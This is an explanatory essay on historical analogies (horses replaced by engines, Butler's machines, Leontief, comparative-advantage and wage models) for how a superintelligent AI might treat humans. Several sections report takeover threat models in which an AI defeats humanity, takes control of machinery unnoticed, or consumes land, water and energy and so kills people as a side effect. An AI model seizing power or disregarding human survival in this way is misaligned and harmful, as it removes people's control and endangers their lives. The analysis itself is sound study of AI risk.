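# Historical analogies for how a more capable AI might treat humans

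## What the comparisons are meant to predict

A historical analogy for advanced AI uses a past episode, such as the replacement of horses by engines or the Spanish conquest of Mexico, to infer how machines more capable than humans would treat humans. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have drawn very different conclusions from such analogies. Some expect humans to be replaced, as cart horses were. Others compare humans to dogs, which often live well in the care of a more intelligent species, or to ants killed when people build on their nests.

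Writers turn to historical analogies because nobody has seen the kind of AI they are trying to predict. Most have in mind superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at practically every mental task. As of December 2026, no such system exists. Existing systems are strong and improving fast, but none has yet been in a position to decide what becomes of humanity. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, calls superhuman AI "in a real sense unprecedented" but still collects precedents for it.

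### How an argument by analogy works

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued by analogy that there might be life on other planets, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* uses Reid's argument as a specimen of the kind. It goes like this:

1. Reid starts from a *source case*, something he knows well: the Earth. The case he wants to learn about, the *target case*, is the other planets.
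2. He lists features that the two share. The planets go round the sun and take their light from it, they turn on an axis, and several have moons.
3. He picks a further feature of the Earth, that things live on it, and carries it over to the planets.
4. Against this he has to set the *disanalogies*, the differences between source and target that bear on the conclusion. Venus, as it turned out, is hot enough to melt lead.

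Reid claimed only that it was "not unreasonable to think" there was life on other planets. The conclusion of an argument from analogy never follows with certainty, but its support can range from feeble to very good. Engineers have predicted the stresses in a planned structure by running water through a model, and they could rely on the answer because equations of the same form govern both. Reid's list of resemblances is respectable, but he had no comparable reason to rely on it, since having a moon has no obvious connection with having inhabitants.

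The predictive value of a comparison depends on whether the two cases share the features that produced the result in the source case, more than on how many features they share. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding in both cases, whether or not the things related are alike. An objection to the horse comparison would therefore need to show that the relation between tractor, horse and farmer has no counterpart in a world with AI. It is not enough to point out that an office worker does not look like a horse, or that a language model does not look like a tractor.

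### Power, need and concern

How AI would treat humans depends on whether it could dominate them, whether it would need them, and whether it would care about them. The analogies often mix these questions, even though evidence about one is frequently not evidence about the others.

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, argues that even AIs no cleverer than people could win a conflict if they quickly came to rival human civilisation in numbers and resources. The argument is only about power, so a reader could accept all of it and still not know what the AIs would do after winning.

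The essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* does not carefully separate the prediction that cleverer systems would end up in control from the prediction that they would end up "treating us as casually as we have treated other animals". It pairs thirteen ways in which superintelligence could go wrong with historical cases, and its cases of unequal power include Pizarro in Peru, the Norman knights, the Bolsheviks in 1917 and Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet is decent evidence that software can get control of machinery without its operators noticing, but it is no evidence about how a ruling AI would regard people. The essay connects the two predictions by arguing that once humans lose power their preferences stop mattering, "not because the system is hostile" but because humans can no longer enforce them. Losing power would indeed leave humans subject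 to whatever the AI wants, but it doesn't determine what the AI wants. Parents hold nearly all the power over a small child, and Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, lists parents and children alongside humans and animals as partial models for the relation between AI and humanity. The two models imply very different treatment of the weaker party.

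Something has *instrumental value* to an agent when it is useful for something else. An agent has *intrinsic concern* for a being when it cares about that being for its own sake, useful or not. A carter who feeds his horse because a starved horse cannot pull a load values it instrumentally. If he keeps feeding it after it goes lame, and gets nothing for doing so, he probably cares about the horse for its own sake.

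While the horse is sound, the two carters behave alike. An observer can't tell the motive behind good treatment until the usefulness ends, which is why so many of the source cases in this debate involve somebody who stopped being useful.

Some reasons an AI might have for keeping humans around look like concern but are closer to usefulness. Van Belle suggests that an AI might judge humanity by aesthetic appreciation or historical significance as well as by moral worth and utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think little of such hopes. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page of the book's online companion, addresses the suggestion that an AI with aesthetic preferences will keep humans to make art. They reply that even if humans could satisfy an AI's taste for art (or symmetry, their more neutral example),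 something else might satisfy its taste better, and the AI could look for it. On this view, admiration for human products gives humans no more security than demand for their labour does, since both fail when a substitute turns up.

Van Belle suggests that human experience may have no substitute. A machine with no biological body might be unable to reproduce what it is like to fall in love or enjoy a meal, and a prudent AI would then preserve the creatures that have such experiences. Van Belle gives this idea a "high" confidence rating, but also states that the ratings are subjective and that no empirical evidence supports the list they appear in. Even if the idea is right, humans' value to the AI would be instrumental. It would be unusually durable, but would last only as long as the machine could not reproduce these experiences.

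### Four outcomes

Writers use the historical cases to predict one of four things.

| Outcome | What the AI does | When one would expect it | Cases people cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Puts humans to work, or takes something from them | It needs something humans have and cannot get it more cheaply elsewhere | Enslaved workers, farm animals |
| Neglect | Goes about its business and leaves humans to manage on the rest | It neither needs humans nor cares about them, and they are not in its way | Ants, citizens of some oil states |
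| Removal | Kills or displaces humans | It neither needs them nor cares about them, and it wants what they live on | Horses after the engine, colonised peoples |
| Protection | Gives something up to keep humans safe | It cares about them, or needs them in good condition | Pets |

Being valuable does not guarantee the outcome in the bottom row. Van Belle points out that people value sharks for their fins and rhinoceroses for their horns.

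Even without hostility, an AI that neglects humans could easily end up removing them, because it might want the land, water, air and energy they need. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs care nothing for people and put the world's resources to their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if people rush to build smarter-than-human AI, overwhelmingly the most likely result is that it consumes the Earth in pursuit of some goal and destroys humanity in the process.

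The economist James Miller, in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, is gloomy too, but puts the chance of survival at between ten and forty percent. His best hope is that even an unaligned AI, one whose goals do not match human interests, might see "a practical benefit of preserving humanity" and spare it a small share of the universe's resources. This would not require the AI to care about anyone. Miller and the other two disagree about whether humans would be of any use to it, a question that the examples of horses, whales and enslaved workers might conceivably help answer. *Resources for Chapter 5*, also from the book's online companion, lists four separate questions: what motive an AI would have for wiping humans out, whether they would still be worth trading with, why it would not just leave them alone, and whether a clever enough machine would discover that helping them is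 the right thing to do.

### Butler's horses and dogs

The comparison with animals predates computers. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) begins its short history of worries about AI with the English writer Samuel Butler. On 13 June 1863, while he was farming sheep in New Zealand, Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, as a letter to the editor signed "Cellarius". Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* had come out less than four years earlier.

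Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life. They have developed from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, much faster than any animal has developed. Usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. People also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, which Butler thinks will be to them what intellect has been to humans. He predicts that humans will eventually find themselves "the inferior race", and that man will become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

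Butler expects humans to fare rather well under the machines because the machines will need them. He claims that people treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep kindly on the whole, and that people also depend on animals. If every animal in Great Britain died and foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be terrible. Machines depend on people in the same way, since people fuel them, repair them, turn old ones into new ones and, above all, help produce them. In the terms used above, Butler predicts that machines will both use and protect humans, because humans have instrumental value to them. He also describes the machines as good-tempered and free of jealousy and avarice, but a being can be free of malice towards humans without caring what happens to them.

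Later readers have tended to soften this. When the letter circulated on social media, Hale (2025), in *In 1863, Samuel Butler Predicted AI Would Rise*, took it to mean that humans would become the machines' pets, safe because the machines would have no need to destroy them. But most of the animals Butler names were kept for work or meat, and his machines look after people because they cannot do without them. That dependence gives the machines a much stronger reason to feed people than merely having no need to kill them.

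Butler also saw that machines would depend completely on people only until they could reproduce by themselves, and that people were working towards this, since machines were already helping to make machines. Critch and Russell tell a modern story of what might follow. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing come to trade mostly with one another, until they form a "production web" that can run with no input from outside. Nothing in production or consumption then gives the firms an incentive to protect human well-being, and they begin to exhaust the farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch and Russell wrote the story to make a mechanism vivid, and it is not evidence that the mechanism will operate. It does illustrate how machines that can reproduce without people would no longer have the reason Butler gave for treating us as kindly as we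 treat horses and dogs.

Butler called for war to the death against machines, with every one of them destroyed. He added that if people found this impossible, it proved their servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant the proposal.

In his 1951 radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Alan Turing likened the humiliation of being outthought by machines to that of being superseded by the pig or the rat, but judged the danger from machines to be much closer. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, defended Butler's forecast by name and compared the intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave who ends up controlling his Roman master.

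### Why engines and fuels are favourite cases

Turing's and Wiener's comparisons are about who would be in charge. An earlier book, Wiener's *Cybernetics*, is more useful on whether humans would still be needed. It describes the first industrial revolution as "the devaluation of the human arm by the competition of machinery". In Wiener's example, a labourer with a pick and shovel cannot live on any wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He expected machines to devalue the human brain in the same way, at least in its simpler and more routine decisions.

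Nobody who bought a steam shovel needed to dislike labourers. This is what draws people who think about AI to changes of fuel and machinery. A common reply to their warnings is that a machine would have no reason to hate anyone, and the engine and the oil well offer cases in which hatred played no part. A new source of power or light came in at a lower price, buyers followed the price, and the worth of some living creature changed. The change could cut either way, too. A horse was useful alive and a whale was useful dead, so a cheap substitute ought to have endangered the horse and spared the whale. (What happened to the whales is less tidy than that.)

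These cases differ from that of a superintelligence because the machine did not decide what happened to the animals it replaced. An engine took over the horse's work, but a farmer, who might have been fond of the horse, decided what became of it. A superintelligence could both take over people's work and decide what becomes of them.

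## How engines replaced horses

For about 150 years of industrialization, new machines created more work for horses. Then, in roughly four decades, horses lost nearly all of it. Writers who apply this history to AI have to decide which of the two periods human workers are in now, and people at the time found it hard to tell which one horses were in.

### Canals and railways

Horses had worked for people for more than five thousand years before anyone built a useful steam engine. Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, writes that demand for horses grew throughout the period up to the twentieth century as people became richer and better equipped. At first people wanted horses mostly for war. Between about 1000 AD and the industrial revolution, horses also replaced oxen as the main draft animals on farms.

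England's great age of canals began around 1750. A horse on a towpath can pull about fifty times as much cargo as a horse with a cart, and some observers concluded that the country would soon need far fewer horses. They had assumed that the amount of cargo was fixed. In fact, according to the essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, canals made transport so much cheaper that people sent far more goods, and demand for horses across the country held steady or grew. (Whether the canal routes themselves employed more horses than before is hard to say.)

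The steam railway was a more serious threat, because the locomotive did the pulling itself. In 1831 the owner of a coach service predicted "annihilation", which proved roughly right for coaches that competed directly with a railway. The number of coaches running daily between Liverpool and Manchester fell from twenty-nine in early 1830 to one by 1833. Yet the number of horses working in English transport as a whole quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

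A train leaves its passengers and freight at a station, and somebody has to carry them the rest of the way. Suppose a load used to travel a hundred miles by road, and a railway now covers ninety of those miles. Horses then do a tenth as much work per load, so the total demand for their work rises only if traffic grows more than tenfold. The real fractions varied from route to route, but traffic evidently grew enough to offset the work lost to railways. Railway companies also needed their own horses to move wagons around.

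The same thing happened in the United States. Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015) report in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that the number of horses and mules there rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, while railways were replacing the stagecoach. In England the number of working horses peaked at about 3.25 million in 1901, a century and a half after people began predicting the end of the horse.

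### The combustion engine

Lorries, unlike trains, can carry goods beyond the station. In the calculation above, engines now cover the last ten miles as well as the first ninety, so growth in traffic no longer creates work for horses. Engines replaced horses in towns first. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a study of the tractor in American farming, cites estimates that the number of horses off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925.

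On farms the change took much longer, because the early tractor was a bad substitute for a horse. The petrol tractors of the 1900s were enormous. They could plough and harrow but could not work between the rows of a growing crop. Manufacturers gradually fixed these shortcomings. The Bull of 1913 was small and agile, and Henry Ford's Fordson of 1917 was the first mass-produced model. The Farmall of 1924 could cultivate among growing rows and also power the implement it towed. Rubber tyres, which arrived on new models in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling, and within six years 95 percent of new American tractors had them. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

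It was not obvious from the tractors of 1915 that engines would replace horses entirely. A tractor sales booklet from that year conceded that some horses "will always have to be kept" for light jobs. The magazine *Prairie Farmer* told its readers to take the heavy burdens off the horse but not to do away with it. Both views were reasonable given the machines then on sale.

Olmstead and Rhode estimate the pulling power available on American farms as follows.

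| Year | Draft animals (million horsepower) | Tractors (million horsepower) | Tractors' share of power | Farms with a tractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 11% | 4% |
| 1930 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 40% | 14% |
| 1940 | 13.6 | 25.0 | 65% | 23% |
| 1950 | 7.7 | 54.9 | 88% | 47% |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 86.3 | 97% | 72% (1959) |

Farmers used more than four times as much draft power in 1960 as in 1910, so demand for the work that horses did was growing throughout. Engines met all of that growth and also took over most of the work horses had been doing. The number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and was below 3 million by 1960, a fall of about 89 percent. Brynjolfsson and McAfee put the fall at nearly 88 percent, and *Learning (more) from horse employment history* puts it at 85 percent. These small differences probably come from different starting years and different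 rules about which animals to count.

Tractors and draft animals coexisted on farms for decades. In 1940, 53 percent of farms had horses or mules and no tractor, while fewer than 5 percent had a tractor and no animals. Horses lasted partly because tractors made them cheaper. After inflation, a mature horse cost less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915, and the price of feed fell too. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 percent of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices had already halved in five years as northern farms and cities got rid of their animals. Caterpillar's dealers in California took horses in part exchange and shipped them to the South to keep them off the local market.

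Farmers also rearranged their farms to suit the tractor. In a study of North and South Dakota, 44 percent of the farmers who bought one later worked more land, by an average of 139 acres. Roads changed too. A reader of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* remarked that a horse is probably worse at its old job today than it was in 1900, because the roads are for cars and there is nowhere to tie it up. The same reader suggested that a person whose job is mostly talking to colleagues may find it harder once nearly all the colleagues are AIs, even if the person is as able as before.

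### Where the horses went

The population fell by more than 20 million animals. On farms, most of the decline seems to have happened because breeders stopped producing replacements, not because of mass slaughter.

Olmstead and Rhode explain the breeders' behaviour with the ratio of a grown horse's price to the cost of rearing a colt. Breeding pays if the ratio is above one, but if it is below one, a farmer who needs a horse does better to buy a grown one. Between 1914 and 1960, a permanent 10 percent drop in the ratio reduced the number of colts relative to the whole stock by roughly 7 to 9 percent.

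Breeders anticipated the fall in demand well before most farmers had a tractor. In six important breeding states, the number of registered stallions and jacks (the male donkeys that sire mules) peaked around 1915. By the mid-1920s it was typically less than a third of what it had been ten years earlier. In 1931 the US Department of Agriculture warned that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts a year that the country needed to maintain its stock. The average age of the remaining animals rose from about nine years in 1923 to over twelve and a half in 1935.

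That shortfall was big enough to account for the decline. It came to half of 1.3 million, or 650,000 colts a year, while the number of horses and mules on farms fell by an average of about 565,000 a year between 1918 and 1960. The comparison is rough, since a shrinking herd needs fewer replacements, but it suggests that early killing contributed little to the decline, at least before the Second World War.

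Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, federally inspected meat plants killed 19,000, or 6 percent. That count would not include horses shot by their owners. The share killed at these plants rose in the late 1940s and early 1950s but never reached half. Olmstead and Rhode attribute the low share to people's bonds with their horses, since many farmers kept their old animals after buying a machine.

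The number of horses off farms, however, fell by more than four-fifths between 1920 and 1925, faster than a herd would shrink even if no foals were born. Owners must have sold many of these horses to farmers, and many others must have died or been slaughtered. The figures do not show the proportions.

So the tractor mostly prevented horses from being born, a much milder fate than "replaced" suggests. It was mild because owners already controlled breeding completely. In 1920 the United States had over 8 million geldings (castrated males) and only 129,000 stallions. When the price of a horse fell, owners could shrink the population without violence. Humans decide for themselves whether to have children, so for humanity to dwindle as horses did, an AI would first have to take that decision away from them or make raising a family unaffordable.

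### Leontief's comparison

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, did the most to turn the horse into a warning for human workers. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* dates his comparison to 1966, and he was certainly making it in print by 1979. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) used it to show that high output per worker could be a sign that workers are being replaced. If one divides the harvest by the number of horses still at work, the "productivity" of horses rises throughout their replacement, because the harvest stays the same while the number of horses falls. In the same article, he said that humans are not horses, because they can reason and, in a democracy, vote.

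In a 1982 essay for *Scientific American*, Leontief argued, as Wiener had, that computers were starting to replace mental work as engines had replaced muscle. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes the essay at length. He set out the horse argument most fully a year later, in a chapter for the US National Academy of Engineering that the website Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. Leontief thought that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. He rejected economists' usual reply that displaced workers always find other jobs, saying this was no more a law for people than it had been for horses. Workers could postpone the change by accepting lower pay, just as farmers could have postponed the switch to tractors by feeding their horses fewer oats, but rations can be cut only so far, and tractors keep improving. The fall in horse prices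 after 1915 did delay the switch in this way.

Leontief did not conclude that people would share the horses' fate. He wrote that if horses had been able to join the Republican or Democratic Party, Congress could have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged it to the defence budget. He wanted governments to provide for people in a similar way, through shorter working hours and incomes that did not depend wholly on wages.

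American unemployment was above 10 percent when Leontief's 1982 essay appeared, and he took this as part of a long upward trend, but the trend stopped there. Conversable Economist notes several later periods when unemployment was at or below 5.5 percent, and concludes that Leontief was wrong about jobs but closer to being right in worrying about who would get the income. *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016), a New York Times column, reported that most economists still rejected the analogy.

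The missed forecast counts against Leontief's dates more than against the comparison. Someone who predicted the end of the horse in 1833, when the Liverpool coaches had gone, would have seemed wrong for the rest of the century but been right eventually. The same defence could excuse any failed forecast, so it needs a way to distinguish a period when machines still leave work for horses from one when they are replacing them. History suggests checking whether the machine leaves a neighbouring task undone, as the railway left the journey from the station, and what people buy when they need more capacity. By the mid-1920s horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of new farm power in most years, even though the great majority of farms still kept them.

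Tractors displaced people too. By 1960, on Olmstead and Rhode's lower estimate, they had cut the labour that American farms needed by about 1.7 million workers, or 27 percent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. People who left farming could work in factories, shops and offices, but horses had no such alternative because cars and lorries were taking over their other jobs in the same years. Whether people displaced by AI end up like the farmhands or the horses depends on whether AI also does the work they would move into. A superintelligence, by definition, would do practically all of the mental part of that work.

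### What Brynjolfsson, McAfee and Lowenstein made of it

In 2015, Brynjolfsson and McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that Leontief had asked the right question but overlooked several differences between humans and horses. People want some things only from other people. They go to plays and football matches, return to a bar for its hospitality, and rely on teachers and therapists to form a bond with them. Horses had no similar protection, because their customers were people. Humans also still led machines in dexterity, common sense and new ideas, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected that lead to last at least a decade. That decade has passed, and the lead in new ideas no longer looks safe.

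The remaining differences between humans and horses are political. Humans can own the machines and live on the proceeds, vote for a share if they own nothing, or revolt. As far as anyone can tell, horses did not resist being replaced. These differences are good reasons to expect a better outcome for people who lose their jobs to machines that other people own, but much weaker reasons if a superintelligence holds power itself. Shares and votes work because courts and governments enforce them, and a revolt works only if the rebels have some chance of winning. Leontief's joke about Congress also assumes that Congress is still in charge.

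Lowenstein puts humans in the place of the horses and AI in the place of the humans. In an interview with Manny Rincon-Cruz, who directs Hoover's history working group, he said his paper is about the cost of keeping something that is no longer useful. People were fond of horses, and still are, but not fond enough to set aside vast areas of land forever to grow their feed. He expects an AI with its own goals to face a similar incentive even if it has nothing against humans. He also argues in the paper that neither trade between humans and AIs nor rivalry between AIs would protect people. He would like AI development slowed dramatically or stopped.

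Horses used a lot of land. A mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. Feeding American horses and mules took 93 million acres of cropland in 1915 and 5 million in 1960. Most of the roughly 80 million acres of pasture used by farm horses and mules was also freed, largely for cattle. But the country had, if anything, too much farmland. Olmstead and Rhode think the released land almost surely depressed crop and livestock prices and added to farmers' troubles between the wars. Horses still lost their feed, because no individual farmer had a reason to keep growing it for them. This supports a slightly stronger claim than Lowenstein makes, that an AI could stop providing for humans who depended on it even if it were not short of resources.

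### How fast it happened

Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a short essay called *Horses* in December 2025. In Jones's account, engines improved steadily for two centuries but had little effect on horses until engines became as capable as horses. Then, between 1930 and 1950, the number of horses in the United States fell by 90 percent.

He finds the same pattern in chess, where computers gained about 50 rating points a year from 1985 on. He writes that a grandmaster could expect to win nine games out of ten against a computer in 2000, and to lose nine out of ten a decade later. His last example is his own job, where he and some longer-serving colleagues used to answer about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. Six months after Claude became good enough to answer some of them, 80 percent of those questions had stopped coming,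 and Claude was answering about 30,000 a month.

Jones's figure for the decline of farm horses is wrong. The power of draft animals on American farms fell by 53 percent between 1930 and 1950. Measured from the peak of the horse population, the fall by 1950 was about 70 percent, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. Falling by around 90 percent took from 1918 to 1960. Jones hopes that people will get the two decades he thinks horses had, but farm horses had four. His figure does fit the horses he leaves out, those off the farm, whose numbers fell by 89 percent in the fifteen years to 1925.

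The chess example is also too neat. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Under the standard rating formula, going from winning nine games in ten to losing nine in ten takes a swing of about 760 points. At 50 points a year, that would take fifteen years, not ten. Still, a steady gain in rating produces a fairly abrupt change in who wins, which is all Jones needs to show.

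Jones's own job is harder to interpret. The number of questions rose about eightfold once answers were easy to get, much as the amount of cargo rose once there were canals. Claude answered nearly all of the additional questions, which is more like tractors replacing horses. But answering questions was only part of Jones's job, and he still had the rest. One task at one company could fit either the period when canals increased cargo or the period when tractors replaced horses.

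Employers do not own their staff, which is a better reason than any of those above to think that people could be replaced faster than farm horses were. A farmer who owned a healthy team in 1925 had already paid for it, and the animals might work for another ten years. Even after breeding collapsed, the herd shrank only as fast as it aged. An employer pays its staff month by month, so it has much less reason to wait before replacing them.

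### The horses that are left

By 1999 the horse population of the United States had recovered to about a fifth of its old peak, although horses had practically no work to do and people kept almost all of them for recreation. The Department of Agriculture counted 5.3 million horses and related animals on 1 January of that year, up slightly from a year earlier. Over 3.2 million of them were on farms, which is more than in 1960.

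Yudkowsky and Soares discuss these survivors in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, another page from the online companion to their book. They argue that the remaining horses are there because people like them. A few stayed useful, and others had owners who loved them. Humans would likewise last alongside a superintelligence only if they were useful to it or it cared about them in particular. Yudkowsky and Soares expect neither if developers race ahead, because the AI could find a more efficient use for the matter and energy in human bodies and would be unlikely to care about people even slightly. They add that even fewer real horses would be left if someone had invented an artificial horse that was cheaper, more fun to ride and more loving.

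They describe a collapse in the horse population and a "massive upsurge in death". The collapse is well documented, but the upsurge in death is not, at least on farms, where numbers fell mostly because fewer horses were born.

The numbers support them on the main point, though "like" can mean valuing the services horses provide or caring about the horses themselves. Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that the website Afflictor excerpts. He thought that horses survive mainly because people have peculiar preferences for the services horses provide, such as riding and racing, which have no complete substitute yet. On this view, horses still have instrumental value, but for different services than before. The 1999 count doesn't separate riders who would switch to a good enough mechanical horse from owners who would keep the animal regardless, so it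 can't show how many horses affection alone would support.

The old farm horses are better evidence of affection, because many farmers kept them after getting a tractor. Affection was not the only reason. In 1940 about four-fifths of farms with tractors still had work animals, often for jobs the tractor could not do. But these farmers did not breed another generation. They were attached to the horses they knew but apparently indifferent to whether there would be more. An AI that felt the same way about humans might let everyone now alive die of old age but see no reason for there to be another generation.

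The choice between being useful and being loved also omits horses that are useful only because of a rule. Amish farmers still work with horses because their communities have decided not to replace them with tractors, whatever a tractor costs. Another reader of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* joked that, from a horse's point of view, the Amish are an aligned superintelligence. People could in principle try to build a similar rule into an AI, but they would then have to trust the AI to keep it.

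Horses also depend on their owners more than humans would necessarily depend on an AI. A stabled horse that nobody wants goes hungry, since people own the land and bring the hay. Humans already grow their own food and could keep doing so if an AI merely neglected them. The history of the horse can't show whether an AI would instead take the resources they live on.

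## Whether human workers are in the position of the horse

Many economists reject the horse comparison because a worker can be worse than a machine at every task and still be worth employing. They rely on *comparative advantage*, an idea David Ricardo made famous in 1817. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if doing it means giving up less other work than the machine would have to give up. Unless the machine is better by exactly the same factor at every task, the worker has a comparative advantage in something. In 2015 Joel Mokyr and two co-authors concluded from this that "most workers will still have useful tasks to perform" in a heavily automated economy. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* responds to this argument with a calculation about a horse.

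### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of haulage for each acre it ploughs, while the horse gives up only 5. The horse therefore has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

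Suppose a farmer owns a tractor and a horse, has three acres to plough every day and rents out any spare capacity for haulage. If the tractor ploughs all three acres, it has two-fifths of the day left and hauls 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor hauls 30 ton-miles. The horse's *marginal product*, the extra output it adds, is therefore 10 ton-miles a day, twice what it could haul by itself.

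The horse also has a *subsistence cost*, the minimum cost of keeping it alive and able to work. If haulage pays 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse earns a dollar a day. If its upkeep costs $1.25 a day, the farmer is better off getting rid of it, even though its comparative advantage in ploughing is as large as ever. Comparative advantage determines only which job the horse should do if the farmer keeps it.

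Optimists often add that machines make goods cheaper, so wages go further and consumers have money left over to spend on whatever displaced workers produce next. A World Economic Forum article (2015) points out that the same argument applies to a horse's oats, apples and grooming. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but that wasn't enough to keep horses employed.

It is a little puzzling that this wasn't enough, since a horse could still plough as much as ever. In reply to a reader who raised this, *Learning (more) from horse employment history* guesses that the tractor had not lowered the other costs of keeping a horse, such as shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time. It also admits that this weakens the comparison with human workers. AI might make almost everything people need cheaper, including housing and medicine, and then a person could live on a very low wage.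 Whether people could still support themselves by working would depend on whether wages fell faster than the cost of living.

### Three differences between workers and horses

In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) concedes that comparative advantage does not guarantee anyone a living wage. He still expects people to escape the fate of horses because AI is an imperfect substitute for them, they can use new technology, and they own the AI.

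A *perfect substitute* replaces the original at the same rate in every task. If one AI does the work of ten software engineers, it must also do the work of ten mechanics, ten piano teachers and ten economists. An AI that was better than people at everything, but by different amounts, would not be a perfect substitute. Computers have always been uneven in this way, since they multiply ten-digit numbers easily but have trouble moving around a room. Tabarrok argues that as long as AI is uneven, more of it raises how much each person can produce, because a person who takes on one task frees AIs for the tasks they do best. He thinks engines were about a hundred times better than horses at all of a horse's jobs, so horses gained nothing from specialising.

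This does not fit the history of the horse very well. The tractor in the example does the work of five horses at ploughing and ten at haulage, so it is an imperfect substitute, yet the farmer may still get rid of the horse. Until the 1920s, real tractors were even more uneven across tasks, which delayed the horses' replacement by some years but did not prevent it.

Tabarrok's claim that imperfect substitution "unambiguously raises" what people can produce is also too strong. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is infinite for perfect substitutes. Tabarrok cites a figure of just under 2 for high-skilled and low-skilled workers. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), if capital earns about a third of income, as textbooks usually assume, additional AI raises wages when the elasticity is below 3 and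 lowers them when it is above 3. AI that replaced people only as easily as high-skilled and low-skilled workers replace each other would therefore raise wages. At an elasticity of 5, AI would lower wages even though it was still far from a perfect substitute. Nobody yet knows what the elasticity between people and advanced AI will be.

Tabarrok points out that a farmer, unlike a horse, can drive a tractor. Farmers still earn a decent living although food has become very cheap, because machines let each of them grow so much more. But better technology, such as canals, also made horses more valuable until someone built a machine that didn't need a horse. People are far more versatile than horses, which should help them for longer, but it would not help if equipment worked just as well without them.

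Tabarrok expects people to keep finding a place in production, for instance by running teams of AIs as a professor runs a research lab. In a June 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that this could be hard if firms organise whole production processes around AIs that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in a form people cannot read. Trammell agreed that a person doing the last tenth of such a job could reduce the quality or speed of the whole.

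The claim about ownership is that whoever owns the AIs will have more to spend and will spend much of it on things people make. Tabarrok remarks that Google has made anyone with a computer far more productive, but that people spend the gains on restaurants and healthcare, not on Google. The claim assumes both that owners would keep their wealth and that they would spend it on other people's work. The history of landowners and oil states bears on the first assumption, and economists dispute the second in a separate debate described below.

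He names two developments that would undermine his case. Robots might improve greatly while AI's "raw intelligence" stagnated. The world would then have fairly expensive machines that replaced workers without making the world much richer. Or AIs might produce some new good that people could not make and that absorbed most of everyone's income, such as status goods in a virtual world where people spent most of their lives.

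### How wages could fall below subsistence

Tabarrok was partly answering Matthew Barnett, who set out the pessimistic case a month earlier in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can stand in for human workers in every task, physical ones included. Barnett starts from a standard formula for a country's output:

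Y = A L^a K^b

Suppose output is A L^a K^b, where L is the amount of labour, K is the amount of capital (buildings, machines, roads) and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market the wage equals the marginal product of labour, which is a A L^(a−1) K^b. Since a is less than 1, the wage falls as labour grows. If AGI can do any job, adding AGIs is like adding workers. With a at two-thirds, eight times as much labour would halve the wage if capital and technology stayed the same.

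They would not stay the same, as Barnett himself says, because AGIs could build factories and do research. If capital also grew eightfold and b was one-third, the wage would return to its original level. But capital might lag for some time. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be an enormous undertaking.

For the long run, Barnett worries more about inputs that investment cannot increase, such as land and energy. Suppose labour, capital and land have exponents of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the production function. Each time labour and capital double on the same land, the wage drops by about 7 percent unless technology improves. This is roughly why most people were poor before the Industrial Revolution, when population growth absorbed the gains from slow technical progress. Since then, progress has been fast enough to raise wages,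 and Barnett thinks AGI could speed it up further for many years. He doesn't think such progress can last forever. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

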